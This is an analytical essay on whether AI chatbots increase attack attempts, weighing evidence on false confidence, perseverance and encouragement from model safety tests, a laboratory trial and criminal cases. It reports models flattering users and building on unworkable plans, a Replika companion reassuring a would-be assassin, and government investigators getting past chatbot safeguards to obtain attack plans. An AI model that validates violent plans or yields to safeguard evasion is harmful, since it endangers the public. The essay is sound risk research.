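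Would-be attackers probably also have trouble judging how much AI helps them. A fluent answer is easy to mistake for a correct one, and someone working from a written plan won't discover its mistakes until they try to carry it out. The developers in METR's study misjudged the effect of AI even though they had finished the work and knew the projects thoroughly, and a beginner planning something in an unfamiliar science has much less to go on.

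The effect may differ in size for attackers. A developer or a test-taker loses little by being overconfident, while an attacker risks prison and perhaps death, and so has more reason to check. But a person who badly wants a plan to work may not look hard for its faults. The participants in these studies were also judging work they were already doing or had just done. Someone deciding whether to start an attack has to predict how a project lasting months will turn out, and none of the studies shows how AI affects such predictions.

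### Encouragement of plans that would fail

False confidence is more likely if chatbots encourage bad ideas. In 2026 Anthropic published evidence of this in the system card (a safety report issued with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model released only to selected organisations. More than a dozen experts had tested whether a version without the usual safeguards could help with a biological or chemical attack.

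The experts' median rating was that the model saved them meaningful time. But they said that it tended to overcomplicate things and that it stated speculation as confidently as established fact. One wrote that it had suggested incorrect technical solutions "which would actually guarantee failure". The experts also found that it failed to challenge users' flawed assumptions and elaborated on ideas it should have criticised.

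In a separate test, ten biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had up to 16 hours with the model to write a plan for a catastrophic attack. Independent graders judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They too noticed that the model had sometimes developed a user's unworkable idea without questioning the premise.

A third test shows that a plan can look better and still not work. Biologists wrote instructions for a difficult virology procedure, and graders checked them for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best set of instructions still contained two. Someone who found and fixed those two would be much closer to succeeding, but someone who missed them might well feel ready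 to begin, because the instructions were mostly right.

Beginners are the least able to notice a model's mistakes. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that this impression might arise partly because people struggle to recognise errors outside their own field. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied the history of biological weapons programmes, similarly argues in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

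Newer models have improved in some ways. Outside testers of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, told Anthropic that it was more realistic and self-critical than Mythos Preview. They also found that it often noticed a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request without advising the user to reconsider. Its first plans were so optimistic that testers repeatedly had to make it revise or withdraw them. In the chemistry tests, it presented invented figures as confidently as figures from a source, and testers could tell them apart only by recalculating them.

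Five teams of three also used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic attack. The non-expert teams rated its help as moderate to high at most stages, but assessors who looked closely found critical gaps in every plan. The help may have been real, since a plan can improve a great deal and still fail. But a team that relied only on its own assessment would have overrated its plan.

Testers of Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) disagreed about whether it corrected people. A group of Anthropic's science fellows said that it pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad ones. According to the combined feedback, though, the model reassured users that practical obstacles wouldn't be a problem, then readily changed the plan when someone challenged it. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to question the advice caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. The model could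 therefore make a project look easier to an enthusiastic beginner than to a sceptical expert.

This evidence comes from small tests, mostly of versions of Anthropic's models with the safeguards removed, which the company says may be worse in this respect than the ones it releases. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to run larger tests with human participants and to commission independent assessments. Anthropic has since released newer models, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found them clearer than their predecessors. Clearer writing makes good advice easier to follow, but it could also make bad advice more convincing.

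Some of the confidence people get from these models is deserved. Anthropic asked small teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Expert graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and with Mythos 5 the teams did it in 16 hours. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, though they may have meant in the time available. People who have had this experience are right to think that AI makes scientific planning much faster, but a beginner might easily make the mistake of assuming that it speeds up laboratory work by as much.

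### When AI makes a project look harder

Most widely used chatbots refuse openly dangerous requests, which could discourage people. A refusal leaves users with more work to do and may make them think someone is watching. Both raise C, the expected cost in the previous section's decision rule. A refusal may also remind some people that what they are considering is wrong.

Refusals don't seem to have hindered participants much in Zhang and colleagues' study. Almost 90% of those with chatbots gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. In its summary of the study, Scale AI argues that refusals are easy to recognise and get around.

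That result is weaker evidence about attackers than it looks. The participants were answering test questions, many of which a chatbot would be unlikely to refuse, and when they didn't mention any trouble, the researchers inferred that they had none. A refusal also could not frighten the participants, because they had permission to be there and weren't planning anything. Someone planning an attack has to wonder whether the AI company keeps records and might call the police. The hijacking studies suggest that visible security can deter people, but nobody has measured whether fear of monitoring by an AI company does too.

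The timing of a refusal could matter too. In August 2026, Anthropic relaxed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 that switch the user to a less capable model when a question about biology looks risky. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change reduced these switches by about 85% in testing and was meant to stop the safeguards from interfering with ordinary questions about health and education. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the safeguards still block work that can be used for good or harm in fields such as virology and toxicology.

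This benefits students and patients. It also means someone starting to consider an attack could get good answers to their first, general questions and be refused only later. If the decision to start depends mostly on how hard the first steps look, a late refusal will do less to stop them from starting. By then they may already believe the project is feasible and see the refusal as a problem to get around.

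A refusal could even encourage a user. Zawahiri became interested in biological weapons because his enemies seemed so worried about them, and a user might conclude that a chatbot wouldn't withhold an answer unless the answer worked. Candidly explaining why such projects usually fail avoids this problem and directly lowers the user's estimate of their chance of success. But if the explanation is too specific, a capable attacker can learn from it what to fix. Chatbots can safely be frank about how often people fail, how long they spend and how many get caught, but not about the technical reasons for failure.

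### What false confidence does to the number of attacks

Newcomers who attempt an attack out of false confidence are likely to be less capable than the attackers who would have tried anyway, since most of them won't be able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

This changes the result for the case in which only people's belief in their chances improves. Suppose that each of the 400 newcomers has a 0.1% chance of success, while the original 100 still have a 1% chance. The expected number of successes is then 1.4, compared with 1 without AI and 5 if the newcomers were equally able. If the original 100 also follow the chatbot's bad advice and their chance falls to 0.5%, the expected number is 0.9, slightly lower than without AI even though there are five times as many attempts.

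False confidence can also draw people away from attacks they could have carried out. Someone who gives up a plan to use a gun and spends a year on a hopeless biological project instead is less dangerous, at least for that year. But false confidence adds danger when the person would otherwise have done nothing, because even an incompetent attempt might injure people or, with luck, succeed.

Zhang and colleagues propose deliberately giving dangerous users false confidence. They argue that plausible but wrong answers may deter these users better than refusals do, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere, while people given a wrong answer pursue an approach that fails. Their experiment had no group that received deliberately false answers, so it didn't test this. The proposal would probably lower the success rate per attempt, but it could also lead more people to try. If the number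 of attempts doubled, successful attacks would decrease only if the success rate fell by more than half. The proposal would also mislead any honest researcher whom the system misidentified as an attacker.

No study has measured whether using AI makes people more willing to attempt an attack. There is fairly good evidence that AI can make hard tasks look easier than they are, but the claim that people are more likely to start an attack if they think it is easier rests on the decision rule and the older evidence about hijackers and terrorist groups.

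Researchers could test part of that step safely. They could describe a difficult but harmless laboratory project to volunteers, offer a prize for completing it, and let half of them discuss it with a chatbot before deciding whether to sign up. Comparing the two groups' sign-up and completion rates would show whether any extra people who signed up after using the chatbot could do the work or only thought they could. The experiment wouldn't show how someone who wants to kill people would respond to the same kind of conversation.

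## How AI could keep discouraged attackers going

Someone who starts an attack because it looks easy will probably discover that it isn't. Laboratory work often fails for beginners, and many would-be attackers may give up long before they come close to succeeding. If AI persuades some of them to carry on, the number of serious attempts will rise even if no more people start.

### Why giving up is a barrier

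The decision rule for starting (p × V > C + A) also works for continuing, except that C now includes only the work still to be done. Suppose someone values a successful attack at 200 months of work and has an alternative worth 10. They begin because they think they have a 20% chance of success and expect the work to take 12 months, so p × V is 40 and C + A is 22. After three months in which nothing has worked, they put their chances at 8% and still expect to need another 12 months. They quit because p × V has fallen to 16, while C + A is still 22.

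But suppose a tutor tells them they made a common mistake and explains how to avoid it. If their estimate recovers to 15%, p × V rises to 30 and they carry on.

Discouragement can stop would-be attackers even if the police never find them and no supplier refuses their orders. Righetti describes how easily a beginner in a laboratory could get stuck. Even good instructions usually need adjusting to local equipment and conditions, so a first try often fails. The beginner has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause and know what to change. Some errors become apparent only at the end, and the beginner then has to start again without knowing which step went wrong.

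A patient AI tutor could make these failures less discouraging. It could suggest a plausible cause, which would make the failure look fixable even if the diagnosis were wrong. It could divide a year's work into steps of a few days, so that the attacker only ever has to decide whether to do a little more. It could also point out how much they have already done. Human experts can do all this too, but an attacker can't safely ask for their help, because an expert might call the police.

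### How long people keep trying

Righetti estimates that, of the individuals and very small groups who spend at least a month trying to make a biological weapon, 32% keep trying for three months, 16% for six, 8% for twelve and 4% for twenty-four. The share still trying after t months is roughly 1/t, so about half of those remaining drop out each time the duration doubles.

There are no direct data on this, so the estimate combines several kinds of evidence. Rose Hadshar used public accounts of two sets of terrorist plots to estimate how many months of work each plot took. In a 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated what proportion of lone attackers would spend at least a given amount of time developing a biological weapon.

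| Evidence | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | over 46% | over 38% | over 23% | over 8% |
| 14 plots by individuals after 2001, mostly with explosives | over 67% | over 33% | over 7% | over 7% |
| Survey: median expert | 50% | 20% | 8% | – |
| Survey: median forecaster | 50% | 25% | 8% | – |
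| Righetti's overall estimate | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

The figures for real plots are minimums because many ended in arrest, and nobody knows how long the plotters would otherwise have continued. But people who lose interest after a few weeks are rarely noticed, so the plots on record probably over-represent persistent attackers. Righetti also used a database of attacks by individuals in North America and Europe, and ranked the attackers' preparations by how much effort each seemed to take. The share of attackers who had made a given kind of preparation fell by about half with each step up in effort.

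So the true share reaching twelve months could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 30%. Righetti also reports the survey inconsistently. The medians in the main text (about 35% at three months, 15% at six and 5% at twelve) are lower than those in the appendix. The table uses the appendix figures.

### What longer efforts would add

Perseverance matters a great deal if success tends to come late, and the people surveyed thought it did. Their median estimates of a science graduate's chance of success were 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. "Success" here means making a known virus in a working laboratory, without interference from the police, and doesn't include carrying out an attack.

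The table below combines these success rates with the perseverance estimates, for 1,000 people who each put in at least a month. This is a new calculation, not Righetti's. It assumes nobody succeeds before three months, and anyone who stops between two milestones (three, six and twelve months) has the success rate of the earlier one. In the last two columns, twice as many people reach each milestone, with no increase in skill.

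| When they stop | Chance of success | People | Successes | People if perseverance doubles | Successes if perseverance doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 months | 0% | 680 | 0 | 360 | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 0.8% | 160 | 1.3 | 320 | 2.6 |
| 6 to 12 months | 3.5% | 80 | 2.8 | 160 | 5.6 |
| After 12 months | 7% | 80 | 5.6 | 160 | 11.2 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 9.7 | 1,000 | 19.4 |

The success rate per starter rises from about 1% to about 1.9%, although AI has taught nobody anything.

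Persuading people to continue adds many more successes per person if they would have quit late than if they would have quit early. Getting an extra 320 people to three months, but no further, would add 2.6 successes. Persuading the 80 people who would have stopped between six and twelve months to continue past twelve would add 2.8.

Doubling perseverance might add less than this, because people who need persuading to stay may be less able than those who stay anyway. If the extra people succeeded at half the usual rate, the overall success rate would be about 1.5%. There may also be less room for improvement, since at the top of Righetti's range 60% of people already reach three months, and that share couldn't double. At the bottom of the range, doubling would raise the success rate only from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

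AI could have a similar effect by speeding people up. In Righetti's example, ten people are willing to spend a month on a weapon, but only two of them would spend three months. One month allows one try, with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three tries, with a 50% chance overall. The 50% figure requires that people learn from their failures, because three independent tries would give only a 27% chance. On average, 1.8 of the ten people succeed without AI, and five succeed if AI lets everyone fit three tries into a month.

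Five would also succeed if AI didn't speed anyone up but persuaded all ten to keep trying for three months. Someone who saw only the number of successes couldn't tell which had happened.

In Righetti's risk model, AI can improve people's laboratory work but doesn't change how long they persevere. Under that assumption, AI would have to help a great deal to make most novices dangerous, because they would need to succeed before giving up after three to six months. If AI also persuaded them to keep going for longer, it could make them dangerous with less technical help.

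### The Active Site trial

There is little direct evidence on whether AI keeps beginners from giving up. Some comes from Active Site's laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory methods. All of them had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions.

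The three core tasks in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find out which procedures to follow and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could retry each task as often as they liked. The paper gives the share of each group that completed each task.

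| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% (4 people) | 7% (5 people) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, AI users did significantly better at growing cells (80% against 63%). Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

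So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, the results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists overestimated both groups' success rates the most.

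AI made more difference to how far people got in a task than to whether they finished it. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks in the table into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. AI users were also more likely to start the tasks. These results suggest that AI helped people past early obstacles, such as working out which method to use.

AI users who completed the first two tasks also needed fewer tries, with a median of five rather than eight for measuring liquids and three rather than four for growing cells. For the other tasks, the median was two in both groups. These figures don't show how many times unsuccessful participants tried before stopping.

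AI had no visible effect on whether people stayed in the trial. Thirteen people in the AI group and twelve in the internet-only group left early or missed too many sessions. Average frustration ratings began at 5.1 in both groups and fell to 4.1 with AI and 4.5 without it. The researchers don't treat this difference as meaningful. But in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study, people with chatbots were more likely to express frustration.

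### What paid volunteers can show about attackers

The dropout figures are weak evidence about attackers. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, so people whose experiments kept failing still had good reason to keep coming. On average, participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions. With so few people leaving, the trial could hardly test whether AI makes people less likely to quit. Anthropic's earlier laboratory trial has a similar problem. Anthropic reports that all eight participants did surprisingly well at the basic tasks, so they had little reason to be discouraged.

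The trial was also short compared with a weapons project. Its 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, while Righetti's perseverance estimates start at one month. An attacker has to decide whether to continue after failing for much longer than that.

Attackers would also have to find and pay for a laboratory, obtain materials and worry about arrest, which could make them quit sooner than the volunteers. But some attackers care far more about their goal than a student cares about a summer study, and they might need no encouragement from a chatbot.

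Participants could, however, neglect a task they found hopeless and work on another without losing pay, which is closer to what a discouraged attacker might do. The AI group progressed further through the steps, which hints that AI could reduce this kind of quitting. But the extra progress may have come from better information rather than greater persistence. Some of it may also have come from the trial's rules, since participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus.

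Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. The trials might understate it because people may take a long time to learn to use AI well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out why an experiment failed. Models have also improved since the trial.

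A trial could measure perseverance more directly by paying participants only if they succeed and letting them leave whenever they like. The researchers could then see whether participants with AI stayed longer, and whether the extra time helped them succeed.

### Aum Shinrikyo's change of weapon

Discouragement can lead a group that is determined to kill to give up on one kind of weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, began trying to develop biological weapons in 1990. Its members sprayed biological material several times in the hope of killing large numbers of people, but these attacks failed. According to Righetti, the cult abandoned agents such as anthrax after several failures and made sarin instead.

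Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of both programmes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, which published it as *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). The researchers interviewed key members of the cult, including some on death row, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. They suggested that the cult's biologists may have failed at one important procedure because they lacked practical skill. A skilled researcher at a leading laboratory had needed six months of practice to learn it.

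Danzig thought chemistry was easier for the cult than biology. In remarks quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can "follow the recipe".

But the cult's first sarin attack failed too. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) describes how members tried to kill the leader of a rival sect in March 1994, but their sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated the people operating it. This didn't put them off, and three months later they released sarin in Matsumoto, killing seven people. In March 1995 they killed thirteen people in Tokyo and injured more than 5,500.

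The cult persisted with sarin after a failure, but not with biological weapons. One plausible reason is that members could see what had gone wrong with the sprayer, and the contamination had shown them that the sarin was dangerous. When a biological attack harms nobody, the attackers can't easily tell which part of the plan failed. A tutor that could diagnose such failures might have kept the cult working on biological weapons for longer.

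It isn't clear that this would have led to more deaths. The cult might eventually have made a biological weapon that worked, or it might have wasted years that it would otherwise have spent on sarin. It had money, members and its own scientists, so it could change weapons more easily than most individuals. A discouraged person working alone may be more likely to give up altogether, in which case persuading them to continue prolongs a danger that would otherwise have ended.

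### Hopeless projects and earlier exits

In the calculation that doubled perseverance, anyone who stays for a year is assumed to have a 7% chance of success. But some people might be unable to do the work, and their chances would be close to zero however long they tried. For them, AI might only prolong a hopeless effort.

In the DNA task in Hong and colleagues' trial, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step except the last. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. AI users made their first requests for materials sooner, but they weren't noticeably quicker to request the right ones. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this trial and Zhang and colleagues' study, argues that AI is lowering the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. If so, more beginners may reach the difficult practical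 work and then stay stuck there.

Longer attempts also give the police more time to catch the attacker, although perhaps not enough to matter. Righetti cites research on lone attackers in which an average of 1,900 days passed between the first act of preparation and arrest, and in 80% of cases it took more than a year. A few extra months might therefore add little risk of arrest, but it is unclear how much the attackers were doing during that time. Even a high risk of arrest would only reduce what an attacker gains from continuing, because someone who has quit has no chance of success.

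AI could also make people give up sooner. An AI that tutors well can recognise that a project is beyond its user and explain why. AI also speeds up the early steps, so people reach the hardest part sooner and may learn in one month, rather than six, that the project is too hard for them. On the survey's figures, a science graduate who quits after one month instead of six loses a 3.5% chance of success.

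Between the second and eighth weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, volunteers who used AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. An attacker relying on a chatbot might also become disappointed and quit, or might look for a better source of help.

Whether AI prolongs attempts probably depends on how frank it is. The uncritical help that Anthropic's testers described would tend to keep people going whether or not they had any chance of success. A franker and more accurate model could discourage the least capable users while helping the most capable ones solve their problems. Fewer attempts would then last long, but each of those would be more likely to succeed.

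## How AI could turn a wish into an act

People often want to do something, believe they could do it, and never begin. The decision rule in the earlier sections leaves this out, because it assumes that people start an attack as soon as it seems worthwhile to them. A chatbot might cause attacks without making them look any easier, by prompting some of these people to begin or by helping someone who has already prepared get past a last moment of doubt.

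### The gap between wanting and doing

Violent thoughts are common. Most of the American students Kenrick and Sheets surveyed for *Homicidal Fantasies* (1993) had imagined killing someone at least once. Few people who have such thoughts intend to act on them, and even fewer do.

People often fail to act even on sincere intentions. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions, many of them about health. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

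People are more likely to do what they intend if they have decided exactly when and where to do it. In an experiment from Gollwitzer and Brandstätter's *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit* (1997), students agreed to write a short report on how they spent Christmas Eve and send it in soon afterwards. The researchers asked half of them to choose a time and place for writing it. About three quarters of those students sent the report, compared with about a third of the others.

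We should be careful about applying this to violence. The students had no reason not to write the report, so those who didn't probably forgot or put it off. Someone who thinks about killing people may hold back out of conscience or fear, and a more specific plan won't necessarily overcome either.

Courts also distinguish between wanting violence and preparing it. In *R v Muhammad Billal* (2026), a Central Criminal Court judge said that Billal, an Islamic State supporter, had moved from extremist interest to commitment and then to "practical preparation". He sentenced Billal for two offences of preparing terrorist acts and four of collecting information.

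Lone attackers often talk to other people before they act. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe and found that 64% had told family or friends that they intended some kind of terrorist act. Those friends and relatives had a chance to object, get help or call the police, though in these cases that often wasn't enough.

### What a chatbot could supply

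A chatbot can turn a vague wish into a concrete next step. Someone who is angry at a company or a government may have no idea what to do about it. A reply that proposes a target and a date supplies the kind of detail that the students in Gollwitzer and Brandstätter's study supplied themselves when they chose a time and place.

A chatbot can also respond within seconds when someone is wavering, and its answer could push them toward an attack or away from one. Before chatbots, a person with doubts at three in the morning would have had to wait until someone else was awake, and might have lost interest by then.

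Approval may matter more than information to a lonely person. Terrorist groups give their members praise and a sense of purpose, while a lone attacker has to find these online or go without them. Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, are designed to be supportive. If a user describes a violent plan as their life's purpose, a supportive answer may amount to approval of the plan.

Finally, a chatbot lets people talk about a plan without telling anyone who might object. If some of the attackers in Gill and colleagues' study had confided in a chatbot instead of their relatives, fewer relatives would have known. These conversations are less private than they seem, because AI companies keep records and sometimes report users to the police, but people who believe they are private may still act differently.

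### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", an AI companion he had created on the app Replika. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* puts the total at more than 5,000 messages, or over 200 a day.

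The sentencing remarks in *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023) describe in unusual detail what Chail did before he started using the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family. In September he searched online for where the Queen would spend Christmas. He looked for a gun on the dark web, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November, before joining Replika on 2 December.

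Three days after joining, he told Sarai he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. On 13 December he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said no. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. He told a psychiatrist that the prospect of being with Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motive.

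Chail received approval, privacy and answers to his doubts only after he had chosen his target and bought his weapon. According to Gizmodo, prosecutors claimed that he hadn't decided to act on his thoughts until he shared them with the chatbot. That is hard to reconcile with the dates, unless prosecutors meant that he had been preparing for something he was not yet sure he would do.

A psychiatrist who treated Chail and one instructed by the prosecution disagreed about whether he was psychotic, but both thought the chatbot's encouragement might have strengthened his resolve. The treating psychiatrist thought his loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to it. But Chail said that several figures he had seen or imagined since childhood, which he sometimes called angels, had also told him he was on the right path, so he might have felt approved of even without Replika.

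The chatbot may also have helped to stop him. On 11 December Chail told Sarai that he would probably die once he achieved his purpose. It replied that it wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live, but it didn't object to killing the Queen. He told the police that he remembered the reply while hiding in the castle grounds, realised that he wasn't a killer, and walked up to an officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

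Chail had been working towards the attack for months, so he almost certainly did not start because of AI. It is much less clear whether he would have gone to Windsor that Christmas without the chatbot, or what he would have done when he got there. He might still have stopped despite his early planning. He later speculated that he would not have gone ahead if the Ministry of Defence Police had given him a job.

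### Three bomb-makers

In other cases the attacker seems to have used AI mainly to look things up. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. He wrote in notes he left behind that the explosion was a wake-up call for the country, and he also wrote about the deaths on his mind. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives in the days before. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

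Livelsberger was an experienced soldier who wanted to die and to make a public statement. A search engine could probably have answered his questions, and the police did not say that the chatbot had encouraged him. He would plausibly have done something very similar without the chatbot.

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. He believed that people should not be born without their consent. The FBI said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Federal prosecutors alleged that a man who shared his views had supplied him with materials and stayed at his home for about two weeks. If so, Bartkus had practical help and approval from another person, and AI probably did not lead him to start.

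A British case from November 2026 comes closer to encouragement. Police raided the home of Charles Thomson, a "doomsday prepper" (someone preparing for the collapse of society), and 80 properties were evacuated. Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) reports that a court heard AI had encouraged Thomson, who had made an explosive device. Preppers collect all sorts of things for an emergency, so the device alone doesn't show that he wanted to attack anyone. If he didn't, AI may have encouraged a dangerous project without turning any wish for violence into an act. "Encouraged" could also mean anything from suggesting a bomb to being cheerful about one he was already building.

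### When the chatbot is the confidant

*OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) describes a Mother Jones investigation into the school shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, who had talked about mass violence with ChatGPT for months. Those conversations went on for much longer than Chail's and could have sustained an idea that would otherwise have faded. But someone already obsessed with violence might have filled a diary with much the same thoughts over those months, so the length of the conversations doesn't show that ChatGPT had this effect.

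A lawsuit against OpenAI makes a stronger claim about influence. A North Carolina man alleges that his estranged wife confided in ChatGPT about their marriage, and that it validated her fears and helped her plan to poison him (KNST AM 790, *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him*, 2026). Prosecutors dropped the criminal charges against her in April 2026 because they could not prove an "overt act". OpenAI said it had banned the user and cooperated with the police.

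The allegations are weak evidence about what ChatGPT did, because they come from someone seeking damages and no court has ruled on them. If they are true, they describe the case that would worry us most, in which someone has an ordinary grievance and no violent group around her, and a chatbot gradually turns the grievance into a plan. To establish this, the court would need to know whether she or the chatbot first suggested poisoning.

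### The Government Accountability Office test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested whether chatbots would help someone plan an attack and released the results in November 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence*. The investigators posed as ordinary users, according to *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026).

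Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes how GAO tested AI platforms on two scenarios, which it chose after talking to experts. One was a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned each to a scenario. It tested each platform once and didn't reveal which platform produced which result.

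All four produced a plan, each in under 12 hours. Two plans were for bombings and two for attacks on the grid, and they included specific targets, times and methods. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, one of whom commanded a fire department's bomb squad, to check whether the plans were feasible. The information wasn't new, but GAO says the platforms assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months.

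The platforms' safeguards reacted in every test, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got past them with common techniques.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems, update their safeguards and use several layers of security. They also said they had made improvements since the spring, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, acknowledged these assurances but concluded that the technology currently "can be dangerous".

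The test is good evidence that a chatbot can give a determined user a detailed plan, including a time and place, which help people turn intentions into actions. Four runs are too few to show how often this would happen. The test also didn't measure how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine, so the saving of weeks or months is an estimate.

Like the volunteers in RAND's experiment, GAO's investigators planned an attack because they were assigned to, so the test can't measure how many more people would attempt one. The investigators also kept going when a platform refused, but someone undecided about violence might give up. Safeguards that barely slow a committed attacker could therefore prevent many attempts.

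### What cases can't show

More than a billion people use AI, so some attackers will use it even if it has no effect on them. Suppose a country has 50 attack plots a year, AI causes none of them, and 40% of plotters ask a chatbot about their plans. Investigators will find 20 plots that involved AI. If the share of plotters who use chatbots later doubles to 80%, investigators will find 40, even though the total number of plots is still 50.

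Terrorist groups that existed long before chatbots have started to use them. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, describes interviews in which Boko Haram militants in Africa said they used chatbots a lot, including to improve their attacks. These militants were already committed to violence, so AI may have made them more effective without adding to their number. The centre's *Tell me how to make a bomb* also analyses twelve violent plots in which people used chatbots. Such cases can help show how attackers use AI, but they can't show how many would have attacked without it, because every case involves AI.

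Individual cases can still be informative if there is a record of what happened before the first relevant conversation. The evidence that AI caused an attempt would be fairly strong if a chatbot suggested the violence to someone who had made no preparations, and that person then acted on the suggestion. It would be weaker if the person already had a target and a weapon, as Chail did. None of the cases here clearly provides the stronger kind of evidence.

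Even proof that AI caused some attacks wouldn't show that it caused more attacks overall. People who change their minds after talking to a chatbot rarely end up in court or in the news. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts, and 20 of them would have attacked someone if chatbots didn't exist. If the chatbot talks 15 of those 20 out of it but leads 10 others to attack, there are 15 attacks instead of 20, even though the chatbot caused 10 of them.

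| | Without chatbots | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Would have attacked anyway | 20 | 5 |
| Attack because of the chatbot | 0 | 10 |
| Total attacks | 20 | 15 |

Reporters who investigated all 15 attacks could correctly conclude that AI had caused 10 of them, but they would have no way of knowing that there would have been 20 attacks without AI.

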